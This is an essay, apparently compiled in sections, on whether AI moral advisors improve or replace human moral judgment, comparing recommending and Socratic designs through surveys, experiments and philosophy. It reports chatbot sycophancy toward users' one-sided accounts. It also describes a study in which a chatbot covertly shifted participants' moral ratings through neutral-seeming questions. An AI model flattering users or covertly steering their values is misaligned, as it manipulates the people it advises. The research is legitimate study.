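# Can AI advisors improve human moral judgment rather than replace it?

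## What it would mean for an AI advisor to improve moral judgment

An AI moral advisor is an AI system that a person consults about what they ought to do, usually a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Moral judgment means noticing what matters in a particular case, weighing the reasons, and deciding what is right, wrong or permissible. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether consulting an AI makes people better at this or just more dependent on it.

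Suppose a woman in sales finds out that a colleague, who is also a close friend, has claimed about $2,000 of private dinners and taxi rides as client expenses over a year. The friend is going through a divorce and is short of money. The woman asks a chatbot whether to report her friend.

The chatbot might answer yes, but tell the user to talk to the friend first and give her a week to go to the finance department herself.

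Or it might list things the woman has left out, without giving a verdict. Her contract may oblige her to report fraud she knows about, so she could lose her own job if she stays silent. The manager who signed the claims may get the blame. The company may be more lenient with someone who comes forward and repays than with someone it catches.

The advisor might instead only ask questions. How does she know the dinners were private? Would she report the same thing if a colleague she disliked had done it? Would it matter if the friend had no divorce to point to?

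An advisor can recommend, inform or question, and an AI built to question is often called a Socratic AI. These roles overlap. A list of facts that all support one option is effectively a recommendation, and the question about the disliked colleague has a fairly obvious expected answer. A chatbot can also do all three within one conversation.

People already use chatbots for both recommending and questioning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes the AI acting as moral arbiter over users' spending, dating, substance use and careers, sometimes for more than 200 exchanges. The users kept asking whether something was okay, answered "you're right" and "I'll do it", and often adopted the AI's standards without any moral reasoning of their own. This is deference, which means adopting an advisor's verdict because the advisor gave it, without assessing the reasons. In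 accounts collected in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users describe something closer to Socratic questioning. They say that talking through a dilemma with an AI let them step back from their first emotional reaction and look at the dilemma from several sides. These are users' own impressions, so they are weak evidence that anyone's judgment improved.

If the woman follows the verdict and it was right, then her aided judgment, meaning how well she judges with the AI at hand, was good. To find out whether she has also become better at judging, we have to take the AI away. Suppose that half a year later another friend, who sits on the board of a charity, tells her over dinner that he steered a contract to his brother, and asks her to keep it to herself. He wants an answer before the bill comes, so she has to decide without the AI. How well she judges then is her unaided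 judgment.

An AI advisor can improve someone's aided judgment (the answers they give while using it) without improving their unaided judgment, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who copies a chatbot's good verdicts for a year has excellent aided judgment but may have learned nothing. If the chatbot instead spends the year persistently questioning them, they may answer no better than before while using it, but much better without it. An experiment that scores only the answers people give while using the AI can't distinguish these outcomes. Much of the disagreement about AI advisors arises because one side is talking about aided judgment and the other about unaided judgment.

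### How many people ask, and who they are

Figures on moral guidance as such are scarce. Surveys mostly ask about its neighbours: personal advice, emotional support, spiritual guidance.

The largest count comes from chat logs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6 percent of these, an automatic classifier found people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up three-quarters of these guidance conversations. Ethics was one of five smaller categories, each with at most 11 percent of them, so it made up less than 1 percent of all conversations. This surely understates how often moral questions come up, because the classifier filed each conversation under its most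 prominent topic. The expense fraud would probably have gone under careers or relationships.

Polls of the general public give roughly similar numbers. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 10 percent used chatbots for emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey for Elon University, classed 27 percent of American adults online as people who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. Of that group, 38 percent, or about a tenth of all adults online, had sought personal advice from an AI in the past six months, and 26 percent had at some point used AI to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Adults under 50 were more than twice as likely as those over 65 to be in the group. Figures were much higher in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on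 AI advisors. Of its 121 participants, 45 percent asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12 percent never did. But 43 percent of them used chatbots several times a day, so they are not representative of the public.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that more religious Americans sought moral advice from AI chatbots more often. The researchers surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in March and September 2025, asking how often they sought such advice on a scale from never to once a day or more. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The correlations with how religious people said they were came to 0.21 and 0.27. These links are modest, but they held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social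 status and politics.

The data best support the explanation that religious participants sought moral advice more often from all sorts of non-religious sources, including chatbots. Taken alone, that general habit accounted for 81 percent of the link in the first study and 66 percent in the second. Seeing chatbots as a trusted authority on moral matters explained a smaller part, and believing that moral questions have objective answers explained almost none. Because participants answered at only one point in time, the studies cannot establish that religious practice causes any of this. Turning to AI for religious guidance seems fairly common. Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* reports that about a third of practicing Christians in the US had used AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the past month.

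Zheng and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people use chatbots in addition to other advisors, not instead of them. This is partly because religious participants with better access to other sources of advice also asked chatbots more, though this pattern did not appear on their other measures. Other reports suggest that chatbots may be replacing some advisors. In Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026), Martin Bekker, a lecturer in Johannesburg, says many of his students have told him they take relationship advice from a chatbot instead of a friend, counsellor or therapist. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a British poll in which more than half of those who had asked an AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family. This matters for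 moral judgment because people lose some practice when a chatbot replaces a friend who argues with them, but may gain some when it replaces nobody.

People ask AI for advice, but most do not trust it to make ethical decisions. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adults in the spring and found that 23 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make such decisions, while 64 percent trusted it not much or not at all. These findings are consistent, because letting an AI decide goes further than asking it for advice. Among the emotional and social users whom Rainie and Husser surveyed, frequent users were more likely to agree that AI makes moral judgments about right and wrong (58 percent of daily users, against 18 percent of those who used it a few times a year).

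### Measuring improvement without picking a moral theory

It seems we can't say the woman's judgment has improved unless we already know whether she should report her friend, and moral theories disagree about cases like that. A utilitarian, who looks only at consequences for everyone's welfare, may reach a different answer from someone who thinks friendship creates duties of its own. Some standards avoid this problem, at least partly, because people with quite different theories would accept them.

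The least controversial measure is getting the facts right. If the dinners were with clients after all, there is nothing to report under any moral theory. But two people can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about loyalty and honesty, so this measure covers only part of moral judgment. It is also hard for a chatbot to meet, because the chatbot has only the user's account. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright, on that account alone, that an absent partner or relative was in the wrong. Such agreement can make someone more certain of a false story. Anthropic's classifier flagged sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall and 25 percent of those about relationships.

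Consistency is easier to test. A researcher can present the same case twice with an irrelevant detail changed and see whether the verdict changes. If the woman would report a colleague she dislikes but shield one she likes, the difference needs explaining, though her explanation might be good. The test's weakness is that people disagree about whether friendship is an irrelevant detail or a moral reason, so somebody has to decide which cases are alike before the scoring starts. A person can also be consistent without judging well, for example by never reporting anyone for anything.

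Another approach is to look at whom she notices. She first describes the problem as involving only herself and her friend, leaving out the manager who signed the claims and the colleagues who would come under suspicion if an auditor found the money missing. Most theories hold that ignorance of the people a judgment affects makes the judgment worse. But she can notice more people without weighing their interests, and her judgment may then be as bad as before. Theories also differ on who should be considered. For AI advisors, the aided score means little because any chatbot can list a dozen affected parties in a few seconds. The important test is whether she thinks of the charity's other bidders at that dinner, without a list in front of her.

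Stability after reflection is an older standard. The political philosopher John Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and verdicts to one another until they fit. A judgment that survives objections seems better founded than one abandoned at the first objection. Researchers tend to measure only whether a judgment persists for some weeks, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) illustrates why that is not enough. Fifty-three participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings and four with a control chatbot that had no such instructions. The shifts were large, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, some towards strictness and others towards leniency. Two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Participants did not notice any attempt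 to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing. The study is small, but the argument does not depend on sample size. The chatbot's instructions determined the direction of the change, so the fact that it lasted two weeks is not evidence that anyone's judgment improved.

The last measure is moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. Of the five measures, this one bears most directly on unaided judgment, because the charity contract is a new case and she has no verdict to copy. Her explanation is weaker evidence than her response to the new case. Fluent people can defend almost anything, people with good judgment sometimes explain it very badly, and a user can memorize the chatbot's reasons as easily as its answer. Judging a new case is harder to fake, but to score it, someone must decide what a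 good response looks like, which brings back the disagreement between moral theories. A careful grader can partly avoid this problem by checking whether she notices the features that matter, such as a conflict of interest or a person who loses out, and leaving her final verdict unscored.

A person might do well on all five and still be wrong. But improvement on several of them at once, when judging without the AI, would be decent evidence that the person's moral judgment had improved. It is hard to see what better evidence someone could have without settling the theory first.

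### Why researchers look at Go and chess

Board games do not have this problem because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program that plays better than the best human can score each move. KataGo, a freely available Go program, estimates a player's chance of winning before and after a move. If the estimate falls from 55 percent to 48, the move lowered the player's chance by seven percentage points compared with the program's own choice. The average drop over a game measures how well the person decided, and researchers can apply the same measure to games played long before the program existed.

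We also know when these programs arrived. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, in March 2016. Professionals had been recording their games for many decades by then, so we can compare their play before and after. Because tournament rules forbid computer help during play, the records show the unaided judgment of people who train with an AI at home. Nothing comparable exists for moral decisions. The measured quality of professional Go moves did rise after 2016, but without a control group we can't be sure that AI was the cause, since other parts of players' training changed in the same years.

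### Three views, and where they part

On one view, an AI should recommend what to do, because it can draw on more facts and apply a person's own values more consistently than the person can. On another, it should ask questions and leave the decision to the user, because people's judgment improves only if they work through the reasons themselves. Proponents of a third view warn that moral judgment is a skill, and that people who let an AI judge for them will lose it through lack of practice, a loss they call moral deskilling.

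Some of the disagreement is about values. Defenders of recommendation can openly argue that if a good AI is always available, unaided moral judgment may not matter much, just as mental arithmetic may not. Their critics answer that many moral decisions come without warning, as at the dinner, and that people have to notice a moral question before they can ask a chatbot about it. They may add that doing the right thing because you understand why it is right is worth more than doing it because you were told to.

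The remaining questions are empirical. The case for recommendation is much stronger if people weigh the advice they get than if they simply adopt it. The warning about lost skill depends on whether people judge worse once the AI is gone, and on whether consulting it replaces practice or is a form of it. The case for Socratic AI depends on whether its questions improve reasoning rather than just steer users more politely, and on whether people will put up with them when they could ask for a verdict instead. Millions of people now take dilemmas like the expense fraud to the same few chatbots. Their judgments might become more alike even if each person judges a little better, and no study of single users can detect that convergence.

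## The case for AI that recommends what to do

People often fall short of values they already hold. Someone who wants her empty cup recycled may not know what it is made of, or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Someone who cares how farmers treat hens has a few seconds at the supermarket and picks eggs by the picture on the box. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) uses examples like these to argue for software that recommends what to do.

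The case for AI that recommends what to do starts from the claim that we judge badly by our own standards. We rarely have the time or attention to collect all the relevant facts. When we do have them, bias distorts how we interpret them, so even people committed to equality make judgments influenced by racist intuitions. Someone who has judged well may still fail to act on that judgment because of weakness of will or bad temper. Governments make such mistakes too. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not.

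### An advisor that works from the user's own values

The user would first tell the software what she cares about, such as animal welfare or fair pay. Few people could write out their moral principles, so the software can also ask how she would judge various cases and infer rules from her answers. Or she can choose a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic moral expert has set up for people who want to live as good Catholics but are unsure what that requires. The software then collects the facts relevant to her values, estimates the likely consequences of each option, and ranks the options by how well they meet her standards. It recommends the top one and shows her the rest. A panel of moral experts would set limits in advance, which Giubilini and Savulescu call moral filters, so that the software would not advise her to kill or steal, whatever her values.

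The design borrows from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say how an "ideal observer" would react to it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, holds them all in mind at once, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion and never contradicts itself. No human fits that description, but software might come closer. One large difference is that Firth's observer gives everybody the same verdict, while the software's verdicts depend on the user's principles. For example, when it tells a user to eat at a certain restaurant, it means that she ought to eat there if her principle is to reduce animal suffering.

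Giubilini and Savulescu think the advisor would strengthen people's autonomy because the user chooses the values, the software helps her live by them, and she can always ignore its advice. The advice might also change her mind about her values. Suppose she calls herself a utilitarian and the software tells her to give away most of her income. She might decide to give more than she does now, settle for a third of her income, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a route to reflective equilibrium and hope the advisor might eventually act as a persuader.

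They are less confident about emotion. Emotions give us quick substitutes for calculation and draw our attention to what matters morally, and the authors think software could do both better. But they concede that it can't replace the feeling of approval by which, on some theories, a person endorses a moral judgment. Knowing the right answer also doesn't make anyone act on it. To help people act on what they know, the authors suggest sensors that warn a user when, say, low blood sugar may be making her aggressive, so that she can put off a difficult conversation.

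The proposal looks strongest where the user's values are clear and she only lacks facts, as with the eggs. The expense fraud is harder. Suppose the woman tells the software that she values both honesty and loyalty to her friends. It can read her contract and find out how the company has treated employees who came forward and repaid the money. Those facts would help her, and they may reveal an option that serves both values, such as persuading the friend to confess. If there is no such option, the ranking depends on how much weight honesty gets relative to loyalty, and she asked for advice because she doesn't know. The software could ask her to set the weights, but that is the question she needed help with. It could infer them from her earlier judgments, but those may contain the same partiality towards friends that it was supposed to correct.

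### Supplying the right values

An oracle would solve this problem by supplying the right values along with the facts. If the woman's one firm principle is never to betray a friend, Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor should tell her to keep quiet, unless the expert panel has decided that the filter against stealing also applies to keeping quiet about a theft. An oracle would tell her that her principle is wrong or has exceptions.

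To build an oracle, however, someone has to decide which values are right, or whose judgment to trust about them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist worked through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored each possible response on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked the one she thought right. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts, to apply to new cases. Because it needed one definite answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A doctor who consulted it got an estimate of what one particular ethicist would have said.

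Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a hybrid of programming moral principles into AI and having it learn from human judgments, with the allocation of donor kidneys as their test case. They want AI to help correct for ignorance, confusion and bias. This is more modest than asking AI to be a moral oracle, since two well-informed and unbiased people may still disagree about whether a younger patient should get the kidney.

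A user can tell one of today's chatbots her values and ask for advice that fits them. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of several language models that builds on Giubilini and Savulescu's idea. But if she only describes her problem, the chatbot applies standards from its training. It then works much like an oracle, though nobody has shown that its standards are right.

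### How people rate the advice

No such advisor existed when Giubilini and Savulescu wrote. Researchers can now show people moral answers from chatbots and from humans and ask which are better.

In an early comparison, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short texts. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, wrote one text in each pair. An undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other, and the researchers had picked the best student answers from 68 people's attempts. Only seven participants guessed that a computer was involved.

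Participants preferred GPT-4's text to the students'. The typical participant rated GPT-4's text as more intelligent in three more pairs than the student's. GPT-4 led by two pairs on rationality and on how far participants agreed with the text, and by one pair on trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. There was no difference on compassion. This is weak support for AI as an advisor, because people don't need advice about whether armed robbery is wrong, and the students were beginners.

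A much tougher test is to compare AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) first reported a comparison between his advice and GPT-4's, and *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) published it with a larger second experiment. For the comparison, the researchers used 20 dilemmas from readers that had appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen Appiah's replies, though they gave it one of his other replies as an example of the style. The 187 raters were 100 members of the public, 69 MBA students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy.

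Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a margin of error from a quarter of a point lower to half a point higher. Other raters saw both replies to a dilemma and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. Most of that lead came from the public, who chose GPT-4 about 60 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time and the MBA students 51 percent, but neither figure is reliably different from an even split, and only eleven experts made the comparison. These results suggest that readers found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, which is still remarkable for a model that is now several generations old. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* mentions another study in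 which people rated chatbot answers as more trustworthy and more nuanced than Appiah's.

For defenders of AI that recommends what to do, it would be enough for a chatbot's advice to be as good as a newspaper columnist's, because a chatbot can answer everyone's letters at once and at any hour, while a columnist can answer only a handful a week.

### Knowing that the advice comes from an AI

The second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people in three groups, tested whether people would want such advice if they knew its source. The first group read only the dilemma and preferred to hear from an AI in 27 percent of cases. The second group read both replies with their sources attached and found the AI's more useful in 47 percent of cases. The third group read the replies without sources and found the AI's more useful in 54 percent. The first figure is not directly comparable with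 the other two, because the first group said whom they would like advice from, while the others said which reply was more useful. Only the seven-point gap between the second and third groups cleanly measures the effect of the AI label.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice liked the AI less than people who had not yet read any. These were less emotional problems, such as whether it is all right to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The researchers noticed this afterwards, so it is only a hint that people who ask for advice sometimes want a verdict.

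*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a Google DeepMind co-author, found a similar prejudice by a different method. The researchers used 60 scenarios, many of them standard dilemmas from moral psychology, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They collected yes or no answers with written reasons from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 230 people then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time with the older version and 71 percent with the newer one.

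On everyday questions without moral stakes, the raters agreed more with the human answers. On the most distressing dilemmas, like the footbridge, they agreed more with the AI's, though the difference was clear only for the newer version. In all kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older version's answers and add some typos. With these answers, the raters no longer favored the AI on distressing dilemmas, but they were still biased against answers they believed came from an AI.

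That bias has two possible explanations. People may rate an answer lower because they think a machine wrote it, or they may think a machine wrote it because they dislike the answer. Garcia and colleagues did not assign the labels at random, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Me vs. the machine?* reports an experiment with randomly assigned labels. Everyone read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some were told that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the true source rated the advice as less effective and lower in quality. So the label lowers ratings, and blind comparisons are a fairer test of the advice itself.

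### Why high ratings don't make the advice right

Even a perfectly fair rating only measures what raters think. Nobody can score moral advice the way KataGo scores a Go move. In *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling*, William Isaac, a researcher at the company, makes the same contrast with coding and mathematics, which have correct answers to check against. Raters of moral advice have to judge it by how well it is written and whether they agree with it. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged substance and prose together.

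According to Penn Today, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. If he is right, raters from the same culture should like the advice even on questions where that culture is mistaken. In a slaveholding society, an advisor that reproduced average opinion about slavery would have scored well. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, so we should expect people to rate the replies highly.

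A defender could reply that we can't check Appiah's advice against an answer key either, yet we still think it sensible to ask him. That seems only partly right to me, because readers can also judge him by the arguments he has published over decades and defended against other philosophers' criticism.

Better evidence would come from checking the advice for factual errors and overlooked people, which Aharoni, Meincke, Garcia and their colleagues did not do.

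### Taking a verdict on trust

Suppose the chatbot is right that the woman should talk to her friend, give her a week, and then report her. Some philosophers would still see something wrong with her doing it because the chatbot said so.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses what she calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons. It is fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to believe that eating them is wrong only because she said so. Hills objects to this kind of deference, but not to advice that you assess for yourself.

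Her explanation is that deference doesn't bring moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone with moral understanding can explain a verdict, follow another person's explanation, and work out the verdict from the reasons or the reasons from the verdict, in new cases as well as familiar ones. One person can give another a verdict in a sentence, but these abilities take practice, as swimming does.

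Hills also thinks that people earn less moral credit when they act on someone else's moral judgment. Kant described a shopkeeper who does the right thing for the wrong reason, giving correct change out of self-interest. Hills imagines one who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. This shopkeeper means well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, and Markovits thinks moral advice can also be a good reason to act.

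Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) rejects the idea that moral testimony is a special problem. We rely on it whenever we ask a friend for moral advice, she points out, and this usually seems sensible. One of her examples is close to the expense fraud. Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't tell whether it has become bullying. She knows she is inclined to excuse her friends, but if she tries to correct for that, she may overreact to harmless jokes. Her best option is to ask someone who doesn't share her bias.

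Sliwa also answers the cases that make deference look bad. She describes a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth a ruined suit. She argues that we are disturbed by his need to ask rather than by his asking, which was a good thing given that he didn't know.

The two sides agree on some points. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment may do better to do what someone reliable tells them, just as a person who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy someone who can. The essay *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees with her that testimony gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but adds that this is no reason to ignore it, since ignoring it doesn't bring understanding either. Fileva (2022) argues in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that the main explanations of what is wrong with moral testimony all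 fail, including the one from understanding, but that a moderate suspicion of it is still justified.

Sliwa's argument gives the woman in sales a good reason to ask somebody for advice. She is as partial as Susan, and the manager who signed the claims is better off if she decides well, whether or not she understands why her decision is right. The argument is a weaker reason to ask a chatbot, because Sliwa defends relying on a source that we have grounds to think is reliable and free of our bias. High ratings don't establish that a chatbot is reliable. It has no friendship to protect, but it has only her account to go on, whereas a human friend who knows both her and the manager might notice if she played down the fraud.

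Hills's objection becomes a practical problem as soon as the woman follows the advice, because its first step is to talk to her friend. The friend will ask why she can't just let it go, and "the chatbot said so" is a poor answer. But chatbots usually give reasons, and she could use them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues against Hills that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than a matter of simple deference. On that view, she could learn something from a well-explained recommendation if she thinks about the explanation. Experiments can test whether people do that or just accept the verdict.

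The charity dinner is the harder case for recommendation because the earlier verdict doesn't fit it. It could help her there to have understood that in both cases a friend is asking her for protection at the expense of people outside the friendship. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it.

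Sliwa is more hopeful. She compares moral advice to the help a supervisor gives a trainee doctor in reading X-rays. By relying on someone with a better eye, the trainee gradually learns to see what the supervisor sees. But a trainee often finds out later which patients were ill, and can correct both her own reading and her trust in the supervisor, while the woman may never find out whether she was right to report her friend.

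## The case for AI that asks questions instead of giving answers

Suppose software that ranks a user's options by her own values stops working after a few years. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) suspect her decisions would then be little better than before she started using it. She only had to accept or reject its recommendations, so she got no practice at working out how they followed from her values.

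Lara and Deckers also doubt that users would ever rethink the values that an AI adviser works from. Giubilini and Savulescu hoped that unwelcome advice might prompt users to do so. But people are already slow to change their values, and Lara and Deckers expect them to be even slower when an apparently reliable machine has just based its advice on those values.

### How a Socratic assistant would work

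Their alternative starts with the user's description of her problem and her own provisional answer, not with a list of values. The assistant questions that answer in stages, and she makes the final decision.

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that checks a user's factual claims against the evidence and points out words she uses loosely or in two senses. It also looks for fallacies and contradictions. If she appeals to everyone's happiness in one case and to respect for the individual in another, it asks for a further principle that reconciles them. It tells her what the main ethical theories imply and warns her when her answer is far from common sense or the law, though she may keep that answer. It can also use sensors to tell her when she is too tired or hungry to think well. Once she has decided, it advises her on how to carry out the decision.

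Older teaching software worked similarly. One program was about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time the program asked them whether to grant his request, then showed them material that might change their minds.

A conversation about the expense fraud might go like this. The woman says she will keep quiet because $2,000 is nothing to the company and nobody gets hurt. The assistant asks, "Who approved the claims?" Her manager did. "What would happen to him if an auditor found them?" She hadn't thought about him, and admits that somebody might get hurt. Still, she says she owes her friend loyalty. "Does loyalty mean keeping her secret, or doing what is best for her?" She had assumed these were the same, but her friend could lose her job in the middle of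 a divorce if the company finds out on its own.

Earlier, the woman mentioned a driver whom the company fired for padding his mileage, and said he deserved it. The assistant asks what makes his case different from her friend's. She says that he was greedy and her friend is desperate. The assistant asks whether she knows why he did it, and she says she doesn't. It tells her that philosophers disagree about how far people may favor a friend when others bear the cost, and that her contract may require her to report fraud. It also mentions that the time is one in the morning and asks whether she has to decide tonight. The next day she decides to tell her friend what she knows and offer to go with her to the finance department. The assistant gives advice only after she has made this decision, and the advice is about how to open the conversation with her friend.

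A chatbot that gives recommendations might have suggested much the same thing in its first reply. But she can now give her own answer when her friend asks why she can't just let it go.

### Why the user has to do the work

Lara and Deckers want people to behave better by becoming better at deciding. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the proposal into an assistant called SocrAI, and argues that nobody improves morally without autonomy. For Lara, a person is autonomous if she has examined her values and accepted them as her own, and has the confidence and self-control to act on them. She doesn't need many options, since someone who would never consider stealing is no less free than a thief. A drug that made her more generous would bypass that examination, as would software whose advice she simply accepted. Lara thinks such methods come closer to controlling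 behavior than to improving anyone.

The manager who gets the blame may not care whether she decided autonomously, as long as she decided well. To persuade such a manager, Lara must also claim that people who practice answering such questions will later judge better without the assistant. Lara expects this, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

Lara also wants SocrAI to help users imagine how other people think and feel, if necessary by putting them in someone else's position in virtual reality. He is wary of emotional influence, so SocrAI would have no human or animal form and would not mirror users' moods. Users could pause the conversation at any time and ask where its information came from. He thinks SocrAI could do better than a human teacher using the same method and databases, because it would process information faster, never tire and be available at any hour. In 2021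 he conceded that humans were much more agile in conversation, but that advantage has since largely disappeared.

### Showing instead of telling

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend Socratic AI by distinguishing two ways of learning from someone. Rahij acts as an authority if he tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, but he is what they call a source of inspiration if he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself. An "authority machine" would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an "inspiration machine" might ask her why she would choose it.

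People can learn by inspiration even from an unreliable source. Rahij has a running joke that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She doesn't have to trust Rahij, because she can check. This is a strong argument for Socratic AI, since nobody has shown that chatbots are reliable moral judges. If the woman can see for herself that her manager might take the blame, it doesn't matter whether the chatbot that asked about him has good values. But the argument only applies to what she can check. If the chatbot tells her how courts have treated similar frauds, she will probably have to take its word for it, even if it phrases the information as a question.

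A question doesn't always inspire the user to think. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a verdict phrased as a question. But telling the diner that steak is right because it will give her the most pleasure might make her notice how weak that reason is. Landes and colleagues conclude that the user's attitude matters as much as the wording. She has to take the AI seriously enough to think about its output, but not so seriously that she accepts it without thinking. By this standard, a chatbot that recommends an option and explains why could also be an inspiration machine if the user thinks the explanation through, so their objection applies mainly to advice without reasons.

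Landes and colleagues judge moral improvement by motivation, especially willingness to give up one's own interests for others. Better reasoning may not produce that motivation. Someone could understand why she should confront a friend and still put it off for months. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can't cure a weak will, but they hope that good arguments also move people to act.

### Several mentors who disagree

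Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, like the idea of a Socratic AI but think this version is too bland. They write that the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", and they doubt that an assistant confined to facts, logic and clear definitions would be any wiser than a clever adolescent.

They propose several AI mentors instead, each trained in a different tradition. One might be a virtual version of the Stoic Epictetus, another a virtual Confucius, and others could represent modern thinkers. The mentors would argue with the user and with one another, and she would draw her own conclusions. In the expense case, the Stoic might tell her to worry about her own honesty and not about her friend's anger, which she can't control. The Confucian might say that a good friend corrects her friend's faults. A utilitarian would ask how silence could harm the manager.

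Volkman and Gabriels reason that moral progress has come from people with different views arguing, much as scientists with rival hypotheses expose one another's mistakes. Because nobody knows enough about morality to program the results in advance, Volkman and Gabriels want to model the argument itself. They would judge a user's progress as a teacher judges a philosophy student's, by how clearly, cogently, deeply and sensitively she takes part.

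When they wrote, they could point to a version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, whose output experts often mistook for his own writing. Anyone can now roughly reproduce their system by asking a chatbot to argue as a Stoic and then as a utilitarian. But one model playing several parts may not disagree with itself as deeply as real Stoics and utilitarians disagree with each other.

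An AI that asks questions instead of giving answers may leave the user more confused than before. Volkman and Gabriels accept this and say that a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. That attitude is reasonable in a seminar but less helpful to someone who has to face a friend at work on Monday.

### Choosing the questions

Someone still has to decide what the assistant asks. In the conversation about the expense fraud, it first asked about the manager, and the woman soon doubted her answer. If it had first asked what her friend had done for her over the years, and whether the company would treat her friend fairly, she might have kept quiet. Those questions would have seemed just as neutral.

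Questions can steer people effectively. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot that shifted participants' ratings was instructed to act as a dialogue coach "with neutral position". It was to make lenient participants stricter by raising points such as foreseeable harm "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user". Steering can also be unintentional. *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that both developers and users may be unaware of a chatbot's ethical assumptions, and cites evidence that recent versions of ChatGPT mostly give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. A chatbot with that tendency might well ask more about consequences than about promises.

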